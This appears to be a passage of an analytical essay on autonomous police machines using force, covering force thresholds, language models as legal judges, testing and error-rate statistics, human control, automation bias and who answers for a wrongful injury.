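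| Aid and reporting | Who is hurt and what happened | Follow a fixed duty |

The duty of precaution is missing from the table because it falls mainly on the people who plan the operation. It includes deciding whether to send a machine at all.

"No lethal force to protect property" can be a hard limit, because once it is clear that only property is in danger, there is nothing to weigh. But the machine still has to establish that no person is in danger. A man pouring petrol through a shop's letterbox threatens only property, unless someone is asleep in the flat upstairs. The most dependable limits don't require the machine to perceive anything. For example, a machine without a gun can't shoot someone after mistaking a packet of crisps for a pistol.

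Police records are little help in predicting whether talking would work, because they show how people respond to officers and not to this machine.

Proportionality requires a value judgment even when the forecasts are perfect. Suppose a man has driven home drunk and refuses to get out of his parked car for a test. Officers could drag him out, with a one in twenty chance of breaking his arm. If they wait, he will come out in three hours, but by then he will be sober and they will probably lose the evidence against him. Sensors can't measure whether convicting a drunk driver is worth a one in twenty chance of breaking his arm.

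### One threshold, two answers

A designer can hide such a judgment inside a number. Here is a short specification for a machine that carries an electroshock device and is facing a man with a knife:

```
Estimate p, the chance that he will stab someone in the next ten seconds.

1. If he has dropped the knife, do not use force.
2. If only property is in danger, do not use a weapon.
3. If p is below T, keep talking.
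4. If something milder has a real prospect of stopping him, do that.
5. Otherwise give one shock, then start again.
```

The man is shouting at his brother in a narrow hallway, and nothing milder than a shock would stop him in time. The machine correctly estimates that *p* is 20 per cent. It shocks him if the designer has set *T* at 10 per cent, but keeps talking if *T* is 30 per cent.

The choice of *T* depends on how bad a stabbing is compared with a shock. Let *s* be the harm of a stabbing and *h* the harm of a shock, and assume that a shock always works. Talking then has an expected harm of *ps*, while shocking him has a harm of *h*. The shock does less harm if *ps* > *h*, or *p* > *h*/*s*, so a designer who wants to minimise harm should set *T* at *h*/*s*. A threshold of 10 per cent corresponds to counting a stabbing as ten times as bad as a shock, and 30 per cent to counting it as just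 over three times as bad.

Both settings are defensible. A stabbing can easily kill, which favours the lower threshold. But a shock can kill too, especially if the man falls on his knife, and in 100 such hallways the machine would shock 80 men who were not about to stab anyone. A designer who thinks the state should be especially reluctant to hurt such people could reasonably choose 30 per cent. The two designers might agree about every fact, so better sensors would not settle their disagreement.

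Human officers also act on thresholds, but they seldom state them, and the thresholds probably differ from one officer to the next. People could at least argue about a published threshold, and it would apply to everyone alike. But a bad threshold would affect every encounter the machines had, whereas a reckless officer affects only his own.

A police department could avoid choosing *T* by relying only on fixed constraints, such as letting the machine talk, watch and carry things but never use force. Inspectors could easily check such limits, and the machine would never shock anyone by mistake. But if the man started stabbing his brother, the machine could not use force to stop him.

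### Learning from police records

A department might instead train a model on what its officers have done. The model could pick up patterns that experienced officers follow but can't put into words. But it would learn what officers do, while the standards concern what they ought to do. A model trained on Memphis police records from before the *Garner* ruling might have predicted the shot that killed the boy, and its developers would have counted the prediction as correct.

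Developers could remove unlawful cases from the records, but they would have to find them first. Courts examine only a small share of the force that police use, and American courts judge it by looser standards than the UN's. Many unnecessary shocks and arm locks would therefore stay in the data as ordinary police work. If officers had tended to use more force on people who insulted them, the model would probably do the same.

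Software that forecasts where crime will occur has had a similar problem. Jain, Calacci and Wilson (2024), in *As an AI Language Model, "Yes I Would Recommend Calling the Police"*, cite research showing that such programs contributed to the over-policing of low-income and minority neighbourhoods. Police record more crime where they patrol more, so forecasts based on their records can keep sending them back to the same streets. No published study seems to have tested a model trained on police records to decide when to use force, so it is unknown how closely such a model would copy officers' faults.

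Experts could instead label each recorded decision as right or wrong, and the model could learn from the labels. But experts disagree too. When Hasan and colleagues asked people to rate simulated de-escalation, the variance between raters ranged from 0.14 to 1.9, depending on what they were rating. The researchers attribute this to de-escalation being subjective. Averaging the ratings would produce a single answer, but it might be a compromise that none of the experts would accept.

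### Robots under written law

Another approach is to give the machine the law and have it work out what the law requires. Waldner, Kantaros and colleagues (2026), in *Legislating World-Model-Based Planning with Legal Reasoning*, tried this with a simulated robot arm that pushes a cube across a grid of nine cells. The law forbids pushing the cube into the centre cell. A yellow sign means the robot must first take the cube to a check-in cell. The sign then turns green, and the cube may enter the centre. If the cube has already entered the centre without permission, the sign turns red instead and the robot must stop.

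The researchers wrote these laws in defeasible deontic logic, a formal language for duties and permissions in which one rule can override another. For example, the permission from the green sign overrides the ban on the centre. The logic can also express duties that arise after a violation, such as the robot's duty to move the cube out if it ends up in the centre illegally.

Before each push, a learned model predicts where the cube will go. The logic checks whether that outcome would be legal, and the robot discards any push that fails the check. Over 400 runs, a robot with this legal layer kept the cube out of forbidden cells 64.7 per cent of the time, 5.9 times as often as a robot without it. Most of the remaining violations came from errors in predicting the cube's position. The robot complied in 93 per cent of runs with perfect information, and in 88.7 per cent with a four-centimetre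 safety margin around the cube.

Waldner and colleagues also built a robot that weighed violations against other factors instead of ruling them out. It reached its goal in 95.8 per cent of runs, compared with 66.2 per cent for the robot that discarded illegal pushes, but it broke the law much more often. A police machine that treated the ban on lethal force to protect property in the same way would break it if the property were valuable enough, so the ban has to be a strict limit.

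Even the ban on one cell needed interpretation. It could apply to the midpoint of the cube or to every part of it, and to the whole path or only to places where the cube comes to rest. When Waldner and colleagues rescored the same runs under these readings, the robot's compliance ranged from 65.5 to 97.8 per cent. An engineer would have to choose one reading, probably without the legislator hearing of it. A police standard such as "no more force than necessary" leaves far more to interpret than "stay out of the middle square".

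The approach has one clear advantage over a human officer. The system logs each decision with the rule that applied and the facts behind it, so an investigator can tell whether the machine misread the scene or misapplied the law. But nothing in the robot's law depended on whether an action was necessary or reasonable, so the experiment tested rules, not standards. The robot was also far too slow to deal with a man with a knife. The legal reasoning took only 16.6 milliseconds, but planning each push took 12.5 seconds.

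### Limits that keep working

Force that was lawful when it began can become unlawful a second later, for example if a suspect drops his knife. *Harnessing Embodied Agents* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) presents a separate program that checks each action a robot's planner proposes. The program can allow the action, refuse it, refer it to a person or modify it, for instance by making the robot move more slowly. It then monitors the action while the robot carries it out, and can pause, stop or try to reverse it.

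The researchers tested this on a simulated robot arm with a mobile base, in 1,000 trials with deliberate violations. The program stopped 96.2 per cent of unauthorised actions before they began, compared with 59.5 per cent for simpler fixed rules. Two other filters did equally well at this stage but missed every violation that arose later, because they checked actions only in advance. The new program caught 61.3 per cent of those later violations.

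It was worst at detecting when a person came too close, catching only 24.8 per cent of cases. This was partly deliberate, because the researchers had set it to ignore people except in a setting meant for sharing space with them. They had also chosen the monitoring's sensitivity in each setting, so the 61.3 per cent largely reflects their choices. At the highest sensitivity, detection rose to 96.4 per cent, though they warn that greater sensitivity causes more false alarms.

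The program never rejected a legitimate action, but Qin and colleagues attribute this to their simulation's sharp boundary between permitted and forbidden actions, which police rarely have. Separate monitoring could still enforce a police machine's hard limits, such as a maximum number of shocks, while something else handled the decisions that require judgment.

### Language models as judges

A language model is the obvious candidate for that job, because it can work from a standard in ordinary words without anyone translating it into logic. In *Silicon Formalism*, Posner and Saran (2026) gave GPT-5 a case that 61 American federal judges had already decided in an experiment. A woman was seriously injured in a car crash while her friend was driving, and the question was which state's law should apply. Some versions of the case called for a rule, which was to apply the law of the place where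 the crash happened, and others called for a standard, which was to choose the state with the "most significant relationship" to the case. GPT-5 gave the legally correct answer every time, and the judges 52 per cent of the time.

This is strong evidence that current models can follow legal texts. It is weaker evidence that they can apply open standards, because the experiment treated only one answer under the standard as correct, the state where the woman and her friend both lived. Some of the judges who answered otherwise may have been using the discretion the standard gave them. Posner and Saran also raise the possibility that such strict formalism is dangerous, since judges may depart from the letter of the law to do justice. Policing depends on discretion as well, because an officer who made every arrest the law allowed would make life unbearable for people on his beat.

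Patel and colleagues asked 26 models and 500 people questions with no fixed answer about quantities in 25 legal situations, such as how many minutes a typical traffic stop should take. About half of the people said what would be reasonable and the rest what would be ideal. The models' answers mostly fell within the range of the human ones but varied much less, which in effect turned a standard into a rule. For the traffic stop, the median was 12 minutes among people asked what was reasonable and 15 among the models, and at least half of the models' answers were exactly 15.

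The models also tended to favour the government. When asked how long it may detain an immigrant before deportation, people gave a median answer of 10 days and the models gave 90. The models were given no facts about the case and had to reply with only a number, so they might do better with facts and room to reason. But this kind of bias would matter a great deal in a police machine, because police standards exist largely to restrain the state.

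A model also needs access to the relevant law. In *Evaluating LLMs for Police Decision-Making*, Lee, Kim and Kim (2026) asked GPT-4, Gemini and Claude 75 questions about police work. The models scored between 2.69 and 3.06 out of 5, compared with 3.88 for answers taken from Korean police manuals. The models had no access to these manuals, so their scores are weak evidence of how well they would have applied them.

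### Are the models consistent?

Jain and colleagues found in 2024 that earlier models could be erratic. They gave three models 928 videos from home security cameras and asked, three times for each video, whether a crime was happening and whether someone should call the police. Gemini 1.0 never answered yes to the first question, but recommended calling the police in 46 per cent of its answers to the second. Some of this apparent inconsistency may have been sensible, since people also call the police about suspicions, and about 39 per cent of the videos showed a theft or break-in. The models' recommendations also varied with the racial make-up of the neighbourhood, although the questions did not mention it.

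Newer models are much steadier when only the wording changes. In *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (2026), rephrasing medical cases that involved conflicting values changed fewer than 9 per cent of three frontier models' decisions, which was statistically indistinguishable from the 3 per cent that changed when the models answered again without rephrasing. In *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026), five families of models gave the same verdict on both wordings of at least nine of ten moral dilemmas. Changing people's demographic details had more effect. GPT-5.5 changed its verdict in two of ten scenarios when it answered immediately, and in one of ten when it reasoned first.

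A language model's moral verdict can depend on who tells the story. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) analyses 129,156 verdicts on personal conflicts by four somewhat older models. Superficial changes reversed 7.5 per cent of the verdicts, but telling the same story from another point of view reversed 24.3 per cent. Verdicts on morally ambiguous cases were the least stable. Police often hear one side of a quarrel first, from whoever called them, so a machine with this weakness might treat the caller's opponent as the aggressor.

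Training a model to be consistent doesn't necessarily fix this. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) describes a model trained to argue consistently about moral conflicts. After training, it kept to its verdict when the researchers reordered the material, but it accepted the user's framing of a conflict in 7.5 per cent of cases, up from 5.2. In 44 per cent of cases it still sided with whoever told the story, switching sides when the other person told it. A police machine could therefore pass a consistency test and still repeatedly make the same mistakes.

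### When the machine is unsure

Any of these machines will sometimes be unable to reach a decision because its estimates are too uncertain, its rules conflict or its software has crashed. Engineers say a system fails open if it then lets the action go ahead without checks, and fails closed if it halts the action. Qin and colleagues chose a design that fails closed, but acknowledge that halting can cause harm when time is short.

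A police machine should usually fail closed, withholding force when it cannot determine whether a person is a threat. The state has to show that force was justified, and it could hardly do so if its own machine had been unable to determine this. If a man is alone in a locked flat with a knife, stopping and calling for help probably causes nothing worse than a delay.

A hostage may be killed while the machine waits for a person to answer. Suppose the answer takes 20 seconds. If the hostage-taker has a 1 per cent chance of killing the hostage in any given minute, the risk during the wait is about 1 in 300. If he is counting down and the chance is 50 per cent a minute, the risk is about 1 in 5. Letting the machine shoot without an answer would not solve the problem, because a machine that can't tell the hostage-taker from the hostage might shoot the hostage.

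"Doing nothing" also means different things for different machines. If a robot is pinning a man to the ground when its software fails, freezing in place could suffocate him, so it should let go. A drone above a crowd should fly away and land, since switching off its motors would drop it on the people below. Some actions, such as giving an electric shock, cannot be undone. The program that Qin and colleagues built reversed only 53.3 per cent of failed actions, partly because some of them were irreversible.

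Designers therefore need to choose what the machine does by default when it is in doubt, for each task and each stage of it, and police need to know that default before they send the machine in. If it halts, they should not rely on it alone to save a hostage. Officers would have to be close enough to take over within seconds, which would put some of them back in the danger the machine was supposed to spare them.

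## How could such a machine be tested?

Police who rely on a machine's default need evidence that the machine will follow it and that its decisions before then are good enough. A treaty obliges states to look for such evidence about weapons of war, but police weapons are covered only by guidance, although it is more specific.

### Reviewing new weapons

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare to determine whether using it would break international law "in some or all circumstances". If only some uses would be unlawful, lawyers can approve the weapon with conditions. Buchan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review*, suggests that conditions for AI weapons might include using them only in stable, predictable surroundings or keeping them under direct human control.

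The rule binds more than 170 states, but Buchan cites an estimate that fewer than 20 countries are known to review their weapons. The United States has not joined the protocol but conducts reviews as a matter of policy. The ICRC's *Review of new weapons* notes that the protocol does not specify how to carry out a review. A standing committee or a single official can do it, and governments usually keep the results secret.

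Buchan also warns against trusting good test results too much. If nobody can explain why a system correctly distinguished civilians from combatants in tests, its success may have been luck, and it may behave unpredictably in places unlike those it was trained for. A draft that diplomats discussed in Geneva in 2026 would have required tests in "realistic and variable operational environments", according to the ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026). But in November the United States and Russia opposed a mandate to negotiate a treaty, and the conference ended without agreeing on a mandate (Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026)).

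The nearest equivalent for policing is UN Human Rights' *United Nations Human Rights Guidance on Less-Lethal Weapons in Law Enforcement* (2019), an advance version of the official 2020 edition. It uses "shall" for requirements and "should" for preferences. States "shall" conduct a legal review before they buy a less-lethal weapon and monitor its effects afterwards, but independent testing is only a preference.

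| | Article 36 | UN guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Covers | New weapons, means and methods of warfare | Less-lethal police weapons |
| Legal force | Binds more than 170 states | Not binding in itself |
| Standard | All international law that binds the state | National and international law, especially human rights law |
| Testing | Not specified | Independent of the manufacturer, covering all likely uses and the effects on vulnerable people |
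| After purchase | Not specified | Monitor use and injuries, and publish the results |

The guidance also covers weapons that deliver force by remote control, automatically or autonomously. States should authorise them only if they can ensure that normal use would be lawful. This condition is demanding, but the guidance does not specify what evidence would satisfy it.

Neither text clearly covers an autonomous police machine with a gun, since Article 36 concerns warfare and the guidance concerns less-lethal weapons. An army's lawyers could approve a machine for the battlefield without considering what would happen if a police force later bought it. The ICRC warns that autonomous weapons designed to target people might spread to policing in this way, and thinks using them there would probably violate human rights law.

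### Why policing is harder to test

The ICRC (2026) observes that armies have mostly used autonomous weapons against missiles, radars and warships, generally where there are no civilians. Engineers can test an interceptor by firing practice missiles and counting how many it hits. Everyone agrees on what counts as a miss, though an enemy may invent new tricks. A weapon used against fighters in a crowded town would be much harder to test, for many of the same reasons that a police machine would be.

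People often disagree about whether police behaved well. In *The Subjectivity of Respect in Police Traffic Stops*, Golazizian, Rahmati and colleagues (2026) had 27 people rate how respectful officers and drivers were in recorded Los Angeles traffic stops, on a scale from 1 to 5. Five raters had worked in law enforcement, two had been arrested or imprisoned, and 20 had neither background. Raters with police experience gave drivers an average of 3.97, compared with 3.65 from those with neither background. A rater's group significantly predicted the scores for both officers and drivers, but age, gender and race did not.

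Two people cannot represent everyone who has been arrested, and the raters judged respect, not force. But if people's experience of the police affects how they judge a conversation during a traffic stop, it could easily affect whether they think an electric shock was necessary. A company that chose only former officers to grade its machine might get a better grade than if it also asked people who had been arrested.

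The best outcome in policing is often that nothing happens, which makes success hard to measure. If a machine keeps talking to a man with a knife and he puts it down, nobody knows whether he would have done so anyway, and if it shocks him, nobody knows whether more talking would have worked. Testers could compare average outcomes by randomly assigning some calls to a machine that talks for longer and others to one that uses force more readily. But randomly exposing suspects to more electric shocks would be much harder to justify than randomising the order in which officers are trained, which researchers did in Louisville.

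People will also change how they behave as they get used to the machine. Someone who meets it for the first time may freeze, but a year later people may know that it backs away from anyone who lies down. Good results from the first month could be out of date by the second year. Testers would need to keep repeating the tests and employ people to try to fool the machine. Buchan gives a military example in which someone changes the appearance of a school bus so that a weapon mistakes it for an army vehicle.

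### How many encounters would be enough?

Suppose a machine has handled *n* encounters without using force wrongfully. That does not show that its error rate is zero. If the true rate is *r*, and the encounters are independent and representative, the chance of seeing no errors is

(1 − *r*)^*n*.

The upper limit at 95 per cent confidence on the true rate of wrongful use, *r*, is the value at which the chance of *n* clean encounters is 5 per cent. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and for small rates the logarithm of 1 − *r* is about −*r*, so the limit is roughly 3/*n*. After 300 clean encounters, the true rate could still be as high as 1 in 100. To show that it is below 1 in 50,000, testers would need about 150,000 encounters with no wrongful use, or about 237,000 with one.

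Few police machines do that much work. *Regulating Police Robots*, by Isaacs, Friedman and Heydari, reports that the drones in Chula Vista had answered a little over 16,000 calls by 2023, five years after they started. At that pace, 150,000 calls would take about 45 years. Those drones do not use force, and the paper notes that police have rarely used force with robots of any kind, so there is hardly any field record of it to start from.

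Software changes faster than such a test can be completed. If the manufacturer retrains the model halfway through, the earlier encounters are evidence about a different machine. Buchan thinks an existing weapon needs a new Article 36 review only after a material change, and would not count making a drone lighter to save fuel as one. That rule works for hardware, but retraining can alter a model's behaviour in ways that nobody notices until something goes wrong.

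Testers could save time by concentrating on difficult encounters. Suppose 1.5 per cent of encounters are tense enough for force to be a real possibility, and the machine never makes a serious mistake in the others. An overall rate of 1 serious mistake in 50,000 encounters would then correspond to 1 in 750 tense ones, and testers would need only about 2,250 tense encounters without a serious mistake. The assumption that the machine makes no serious mistakes in calm encounters is the weak point, because an encounter with a teenager eating crisps outside his school would have counted as calm.

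### What officers do now

Any target such as 1 in 50,000 needs a comparison with human officers. *Contacts Between Police and the Public, 2022* (Tapp and Davis, 2024) uses a US government survey to estimate that 49.2 million people aged 16 or over had some contact with police in 2022, and that 748,800 of them experienced force or the threat of it. The 748,800 includes people whom officers only threatened or handcuffed. The most complete source on deaths is *U.S. Police Violence in 2025* (2026) by Campaign Zero, a group that campaigns against police violence.

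| | People | Share of the 49.2 million |
|---|---|---|
| Force or threat of force, 2022 | 748,800 | 1 in 66 |
| Killed by police, 2025 | 1,314 | 1 in 37,000 |
| Killed with gunfire, 2025 | about 1,140 | 1 in 43,000 |
| Killed while unarmed, 2025 | about 290 | 1 in 170,000 |

The shares are rough because they divide deaths in 2025 by contacts in 2022. They also count each person once, however often that person met the police, so the rates per encounter must be lower.

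Given these figures, 1 in 50,000 looks like a poor standard for killing. A machine that wrongfully killed one person in every 50,000 contacts, and dealt with 49.2 million people once each, would wrongfully kill about 980 people in a year. That is three-quarters of all the people American police killed in 2025, including gunmen they shot to save others. Matching the rate at which police kill unarmed people would require a limit of 1 in 170,000, and showing that a machine met it would take about 510,000 test encounters without a wrongful killing.

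The number of unarmed deaths differs from the number of wrongful killings. Campaign Zero includes drivers who died in some police chases and people holding toy guns, whom an officer may have had good reason to fear. It leaves out armed people whom police had no right to shoot. Prosecutors charge officers in about 4 per cent of killings, which would suggest roughly 50 wrongful killings a year, but many unlawful killings probably never lead to a charge. The rate at which human officers kill wrongfully is therefore uncertain by a factor of at least five.

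Data on milder force are worse. Police departments report their use of force to the FBI voluntarily (Kiowa County Press' *Fatal police violence may have declined for the first time in years*). The Washington Post no longer updates its separate count, which recorded 1,175 fatal shootings in 2024 according to Creators Syndicate's *Police Officer Involved Killings Show Modest Decline*. None of these sources shows how many electric shocks or arm locks were unjustified, yet testing a less-lethal machine would require that figure as a baseline.

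A police department would do better to collect its own baseline. It should compare the machine with officers who answer the same kinds of calls, because a machine that attends only armed standoffs would look dangerous compared with officers who mostly take theft reports. The same judges should assess both without knowing which is which. They should also count the people each failed to protect, because otherwise a machine that never intervened would get the best score.

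The officers in the comparison should also have good equipment and training. If the machine is compared with an officer using a pistol at close range, it may look safer only because it keeps officers out of danger. An officer steering a robot from behind cover would have the same advantage, so comparing the machine with that officer would show whether letting the software decide adds any benefit.

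Averages can also hide unequal treatment. Among people who had contact with police in the survey, 3.7 per cent of Black people and 1.4 per cent of white people reported force or the threat of it. A machine could lower the overall rate while widening that gap.

### From mannequins to the street

Companies tend to offer much simpler evidence. EFF objects that public demonstrations of armed school drones show them crashing into stationary mannequins in "pristine, controlled conditions". Such a demonstration can show that the drone flies and hits hard. But even 20 hits out of 20 would be consistent with a failure rate of up to about 14 per cent, and the test wouldn't show how the drone performs against someone who runs or shoots back, or whether a teacher would be mistaken for a gunman. EFF also asks what happens if a gunman shoots at the drone with children behind it.

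A serious test programme would start with perception. Testers would give the machine thousands of recordings for which they already know what people were holding, doing and saying. Some would be dark or blurred, and some would show lawful gun owners or people who cannot hear. This is cheap, nobody gets hurt, and the errors are easy to count. The recordings should resemble ordinary police work, unlike the dramatic incidents that dominated the footage Mustafa and Husain used. Even a perfect score would not show whether the machine could respond appropriately to what it detected.

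The next step is to give the machine decisions to make. The *Field manual* from UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, offers a model for war, with realistic air, land and sea scenarios and legal questions about each. For policing, testers could stop a recording just before an officer acted and ask the machine what it would do. A panel of officers, lawyers and local residents would judge its answer before learning how the encounter ended. Otherwise they might condemn a reasonable decision because a gun turned out to be a toy, or excuse a reckless one because nobody died.

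Testers should publish each group's verdicts separately. If 80 per cent of officers and 40 per cent of residents approve of a shock, the average of 60 per cent describes neither group. A majority cannot make unlawful force lawful, so the lawyers should first exclude whatever the law forbids, leaving the panel to judge the cases where the law allows more than one answer. If the groups remain divided about a use of force, the machine should normally withhold it, as it should when its assessment of a threat is uncertain.

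A test for a machine that can hurt people must also measure harm directly. Lee and colleagues considered 15 qualities for their test of language models in police work, including harmlessness. They kept only five that predicted how police experts and an AI judge rated an answer overall, such as factual accuracy and completeness, and left harmlessness out. That may be reasonable for a test of written answers to questions from manuals, most of which concerned investigations.

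Scenarios also allow paired tests, in which testers change one feature of a person and keep everything else the same. Suppose they run 1,000 pairs that differ only in a man's race, and the machine decides differently in 30 of them. An unbiased machine should be harsher on the Black man in about 15 of those 30. If the machine is harsher on him in 24, the chance of a split at least that uneven in either direction, assuming no bias, is about 1 in 700. This is good evidence of bias in the decision itself, provided that editing the footage hasn't introduced some other difference. The test cannot detect bias in where police send the machine.

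When the two people in a paired test differ in disability or language, testers should check whether both have the same chance of avoiding harm, rather than whether the machine treats them the same way. A machine that treated a deaf man like a hearing one would shout an order, wait three seconds and shock him. It should instead write the order down or give him more time.

Recordings cannot react to the machine, so it also has to be tested with people. In live role-play, the machine could carry a dummy weapon while actors argued with it, ignored it, pretended to surrender or rushed at it. This would reveal problems such as a loudspeaker that frightens people or a robot that blocks the only way out. Role-play would be weaker evidence of how desperate people behave, because actors know that nobody will hurt them, as the volunteers in the virtual school did.

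In the final stage of testing, the unarmed machine would accompany officers on real calls and record what it would have done and when. The officers should not see these decisions at the time, because a recommendation to use force could alarm them, as the gun alert alarmed the principal in Baltimore County. This trial is the best way to find out how often the machine would have hurt someone harmless, because it would include the long stretches of ordinary police work that are missing from collections of dramatic videos.

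An unarmed trial is better at showing that a machine would use force too soon than that it would wait too long. If the machine would have shocked a man after 12 seconds, but the officer kept talking and he surrendered after 40, the shock would have been avoidable. One such case does not prove that the machine misjudged the risk, but 50 of them would be strong evidence. If the officer fired after 12 seconds and the machine would have waited, nobody can tell whether waiting would have saved the man or got the officer killed. People may also treat an unarmed machine differently from one that can hurt them.

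Testers should set the rules for stopping before the trial begins. They might end it as soon as the machine chooses potentially lethal force against someone whom every judge considers harmless. Success should require completing a number of encounters fixed in advance. If testers could declare success whenever the results looked good, even a bad machine could pass by chance, given enough opportunities to stop.

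Strict rules will sometimes reject a good machine. A machine with a true error rate of 1 in 500,000, ten times better than the 1 in 50,000 target, would still have about a one in four chance of making at least one error in 150,000 encounters. The testers could then extend the trial to 237,000 encounters, if they had planned for this. They would also have to decide in advance how to distinguish an isolated error from a fault likely to recur.

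A machine that passed all these tests would still have no record of using force on people in real policing. The first police force to arm it would, in effect, still be testing it, now on people who had not agreed to take part. The UN guidance calls for that police force to publish what happens, with figures broken down where possible by age, sex, disability and ethnic group, and to cooperate with outside monitors. The police would also need a rule for withdrawing the machine, and someone outside the force with the power to apply it.

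## Who must control the force and answer for it?

Withdrawing a bad machine protects the people it would have encountered later. Someone must also be able to stop it from hurting the person it is facing now, and someone must answer for any harm it does. Diplomats and campaigners therefore call for "meaningful human control", meaning enough human involvement to understand, decide on and answer for each use of force, but they disagree about how much is enough.

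### Three human roles

A person can order each use of force, supervise a machine and keep the power to veto it, or set limits beforehand and let the machine act within them.

| Role | Time | Information | Attention | If the human does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orders each use | Enough to judge this person before using force | What he is doing, and what milder options remain | Full, on one encounter | No force |
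| Supervises with a veto | Enough to judge before the machine acts | The same, plus what the machine is about to do | Constant, although usually nothing happens | Force |
| Sets limits beforehand | Days or weeks | Every kind of situation the machine might meet | None during the encounter | Force within the limits |

Holding a veto may be the hardest role to perform well. The supervisor needs to know everything an officer giving the order would need to know, and she also has to notice what the machine is about to do. She may have to react within seconds after hours in which nothing happened.

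Watching several machines makes this harder. Suppose, using invented numbers, that she supervises ten machines, and each proposes force about once an hour at random times. She can freeze a proposal as soon as she sees it, but then needs three minutes to decide, and she doesn't notice new proposals while she is deciding. Ten proposals would take only 30 minutes of her hour, but about a third would arrive while she was busy with another, and the machines would carry those out without anyone having looked at them. If the machines needed her order instead, anyone who needed protection would have to wait for her to decide.

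*Accountability*, part of a framework for police robots from the Policing Project at New York University, would have human operators decide where a robot goes and how it treats people. The robot could make only minor choices, such as how to avoid an obstacle. Only a human operator could hold a conversation through it, and only after identifying herself and her agency. A robot could therefore not talk a man into putting down a knife on its own, but any promises to him would come from a person who can check with the commander.

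### Missiles and arrests

Limits set beforehand can work for a missile defence system. An incoming missile may be less than a minute from a ship, so the crew have little time to judge each one. But they can specify the target in advance by its speed and direction, nobody is inside it, and the right response is almost always to shoot it down. They can also warn aircraft to stay away. Human Rights Watch counts such limits on target type, area and time among the components of meaningful human control, along with an operator who understands the system and can intervene.

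Limits on force can fail even in missile defense. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot batteries misidentified a British Tornado and a US Navy jet as missiles and shot both down, killing three airmen. The rule "shoot down incoming missiles" was sound, but friendly aircraft shared the airspace.

An arrest is much harder to limit in this way. A commander could restrict a machine to adults holding knives in one block of flats on one evening. Those limits would still include a cook, a man defending himself against his brother, and a man about to put his knife down. Adding more limits would not solve this, because whether force is justified depends on what the person does after the commander has set them. A commander can still use limits to cap the harm, for instance by sending a machine without a gun, but someone also has to judge the encounter itself.

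The best counterexample is a gunman firing at pupils, whom a commander could describe in advance almost as clearly as a missile. But the same description would also fit a school guardian firing back at him.

In a 2016 report on protests, Heyns and Maina Kiai, then the UN expert on freedom of assembly, concluded that police must "remain personally in control of the actual delivery or release of force". This requires a person to order each use of force, but would not stop police from using an automatic device against a hostile drone over an empty field, where nobody is the target.

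### Too much trust in the machine

A human who gives every order can still leave the real decision to a computer. Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on automated advice. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick gave volunteers a simulated flight task. Those with a mostly reliable computer aid missed problems that it failed to point out, and sometimes followed its wrong advice even though their other instruments contradicted it. Volunteers without the aid did better at monitoring.

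Experts make the same mistake as those volunteers, who were not pilots. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to classify breast scans with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from about 80 per cent to 20 per cent among the least experienced radiologists and from 82 per cent to 46 per cent among the most experienced. The radiologists had more time than a police officer facing a man with a knife, and nobody was threatening them.

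Police have already arrested people after relying on bad automated advice. In January 2020, Detroit officers arrested Robert Williams for stealing watches after facial recognition software wrongly matched his driving licence photograph to a blurred image of the thief. The match report carried a warning that the result was only an investigative lead. Before the arrest, officers showed his photograph to a security contractor, who picked him out, but this check added little because she had seen the theft only on the same poor footage. Williams spent about 30 hours in custody.

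Better machines could make this problem worse. If a machine is wrong once in 1,000 proposals, a supervisor who approves all of them will be right 999 times and get almost no practice at refusing. Airports deal with this by inserting fake images of weapons into the X-ray scans their staff inspect. A police force could likewise insert simulated mistakes into training sessions, though not into real encounters. It could also require the supervisor to record her own judgment before seeing the machine's advice, though this would add a few seconds.

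### What accountability requires

Accountability in policing requires a report on each use of force, an independent investigation of serious cases, and a remedy for victims. Money is part of a remedy, but a family may also want to know what happened and whether it will happen again. Human Rights Watch explains that states must also prosecute those responsible for gross violations of human rights.

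The UN's 1990 Basic Principles hold superiors responsible if they knew or should have known that their officers were using unlawful force and did not do all they could to stop or report it. Obeying a manifestly unlawful order is also no defence for an officer who had a reasonable chance to refuse it. Replacing officers with machines built to obey removes that chance. A police chief who wanted to clear a peaceful square with rubber bullets would need many officers willing to fire them, but perhaps only one technician willing to send the machines.

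### One wrongful injury

Suppose a neighbour reports a man with a knife on a landing. The man is deaf and holding a television remote. A police machine orders him to drop it, mistakes his silence for defiance and gives him an electric shock. He falls down the stairs and is paralysed.

The operator was supervising four machines and had five seconds to veto the shock, but she was looking at another screen. To convict her of assault, a prosecutor would normally have to prove that she intended the injury or recklessly risked it, and she did nothing. A court might find her negligent, though she could reply that nobody can watch four screens at once.

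Her commander sent the machine in response to a report of a knife. He followed the department's policy, and the manufacturer's tests suggested that the machine could recognise a knife. His fault would be easier to prove if the emergency operator had told him that a deaf man lived there.

The department chose to give one person four machines, and it set the threshold at which the machines use force. This seems the most important decision in the story, but a committee probably made it two years earlier. The manufacturer built the software that misread the remote control, but it would point out that the department chose the threshold and that the machines' instructions required a human supervisor.

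Each of them therefore has a partial excuse, and the blame may fall on whoever was nearest. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Madeleine Elish compared such a person to the part of a car that absorbs the impact of a crash. In 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she wheeled a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Its sensors had detected her more than five seconds earlier, but the software never recognised her as a pedestrian. Uber had switched off the car's automatic emergency braking whenever the software was driving. Prosecutors did not charge Uber, but the safety driver, who had been looking at her phone, later pleaded guilty to endangerment.

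Isaacs and colleagues would divide liability differently. They would hold police responsible for using a working robot maliciously, as they would for any other tool. If the robot malfunctions during a suitable task, they would presume the manufacturer is at fault unless the victim was negligent. If the robot achieves its task in a harmful way that nobody predicted, they would hold both the police and the manufacturer responsible.

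They also suggest that operators should bear more liability as robots become more autonomous, the reverse of the usual proposal for self-driving cars. They reason that software can drive well, but nobody has shown that it judges people better than officers do, so police need an incentive not to automate too much. The incentive makes sense, but the liability should fall mainly on the department, because the operator in this story did not choose how many machines to watch.

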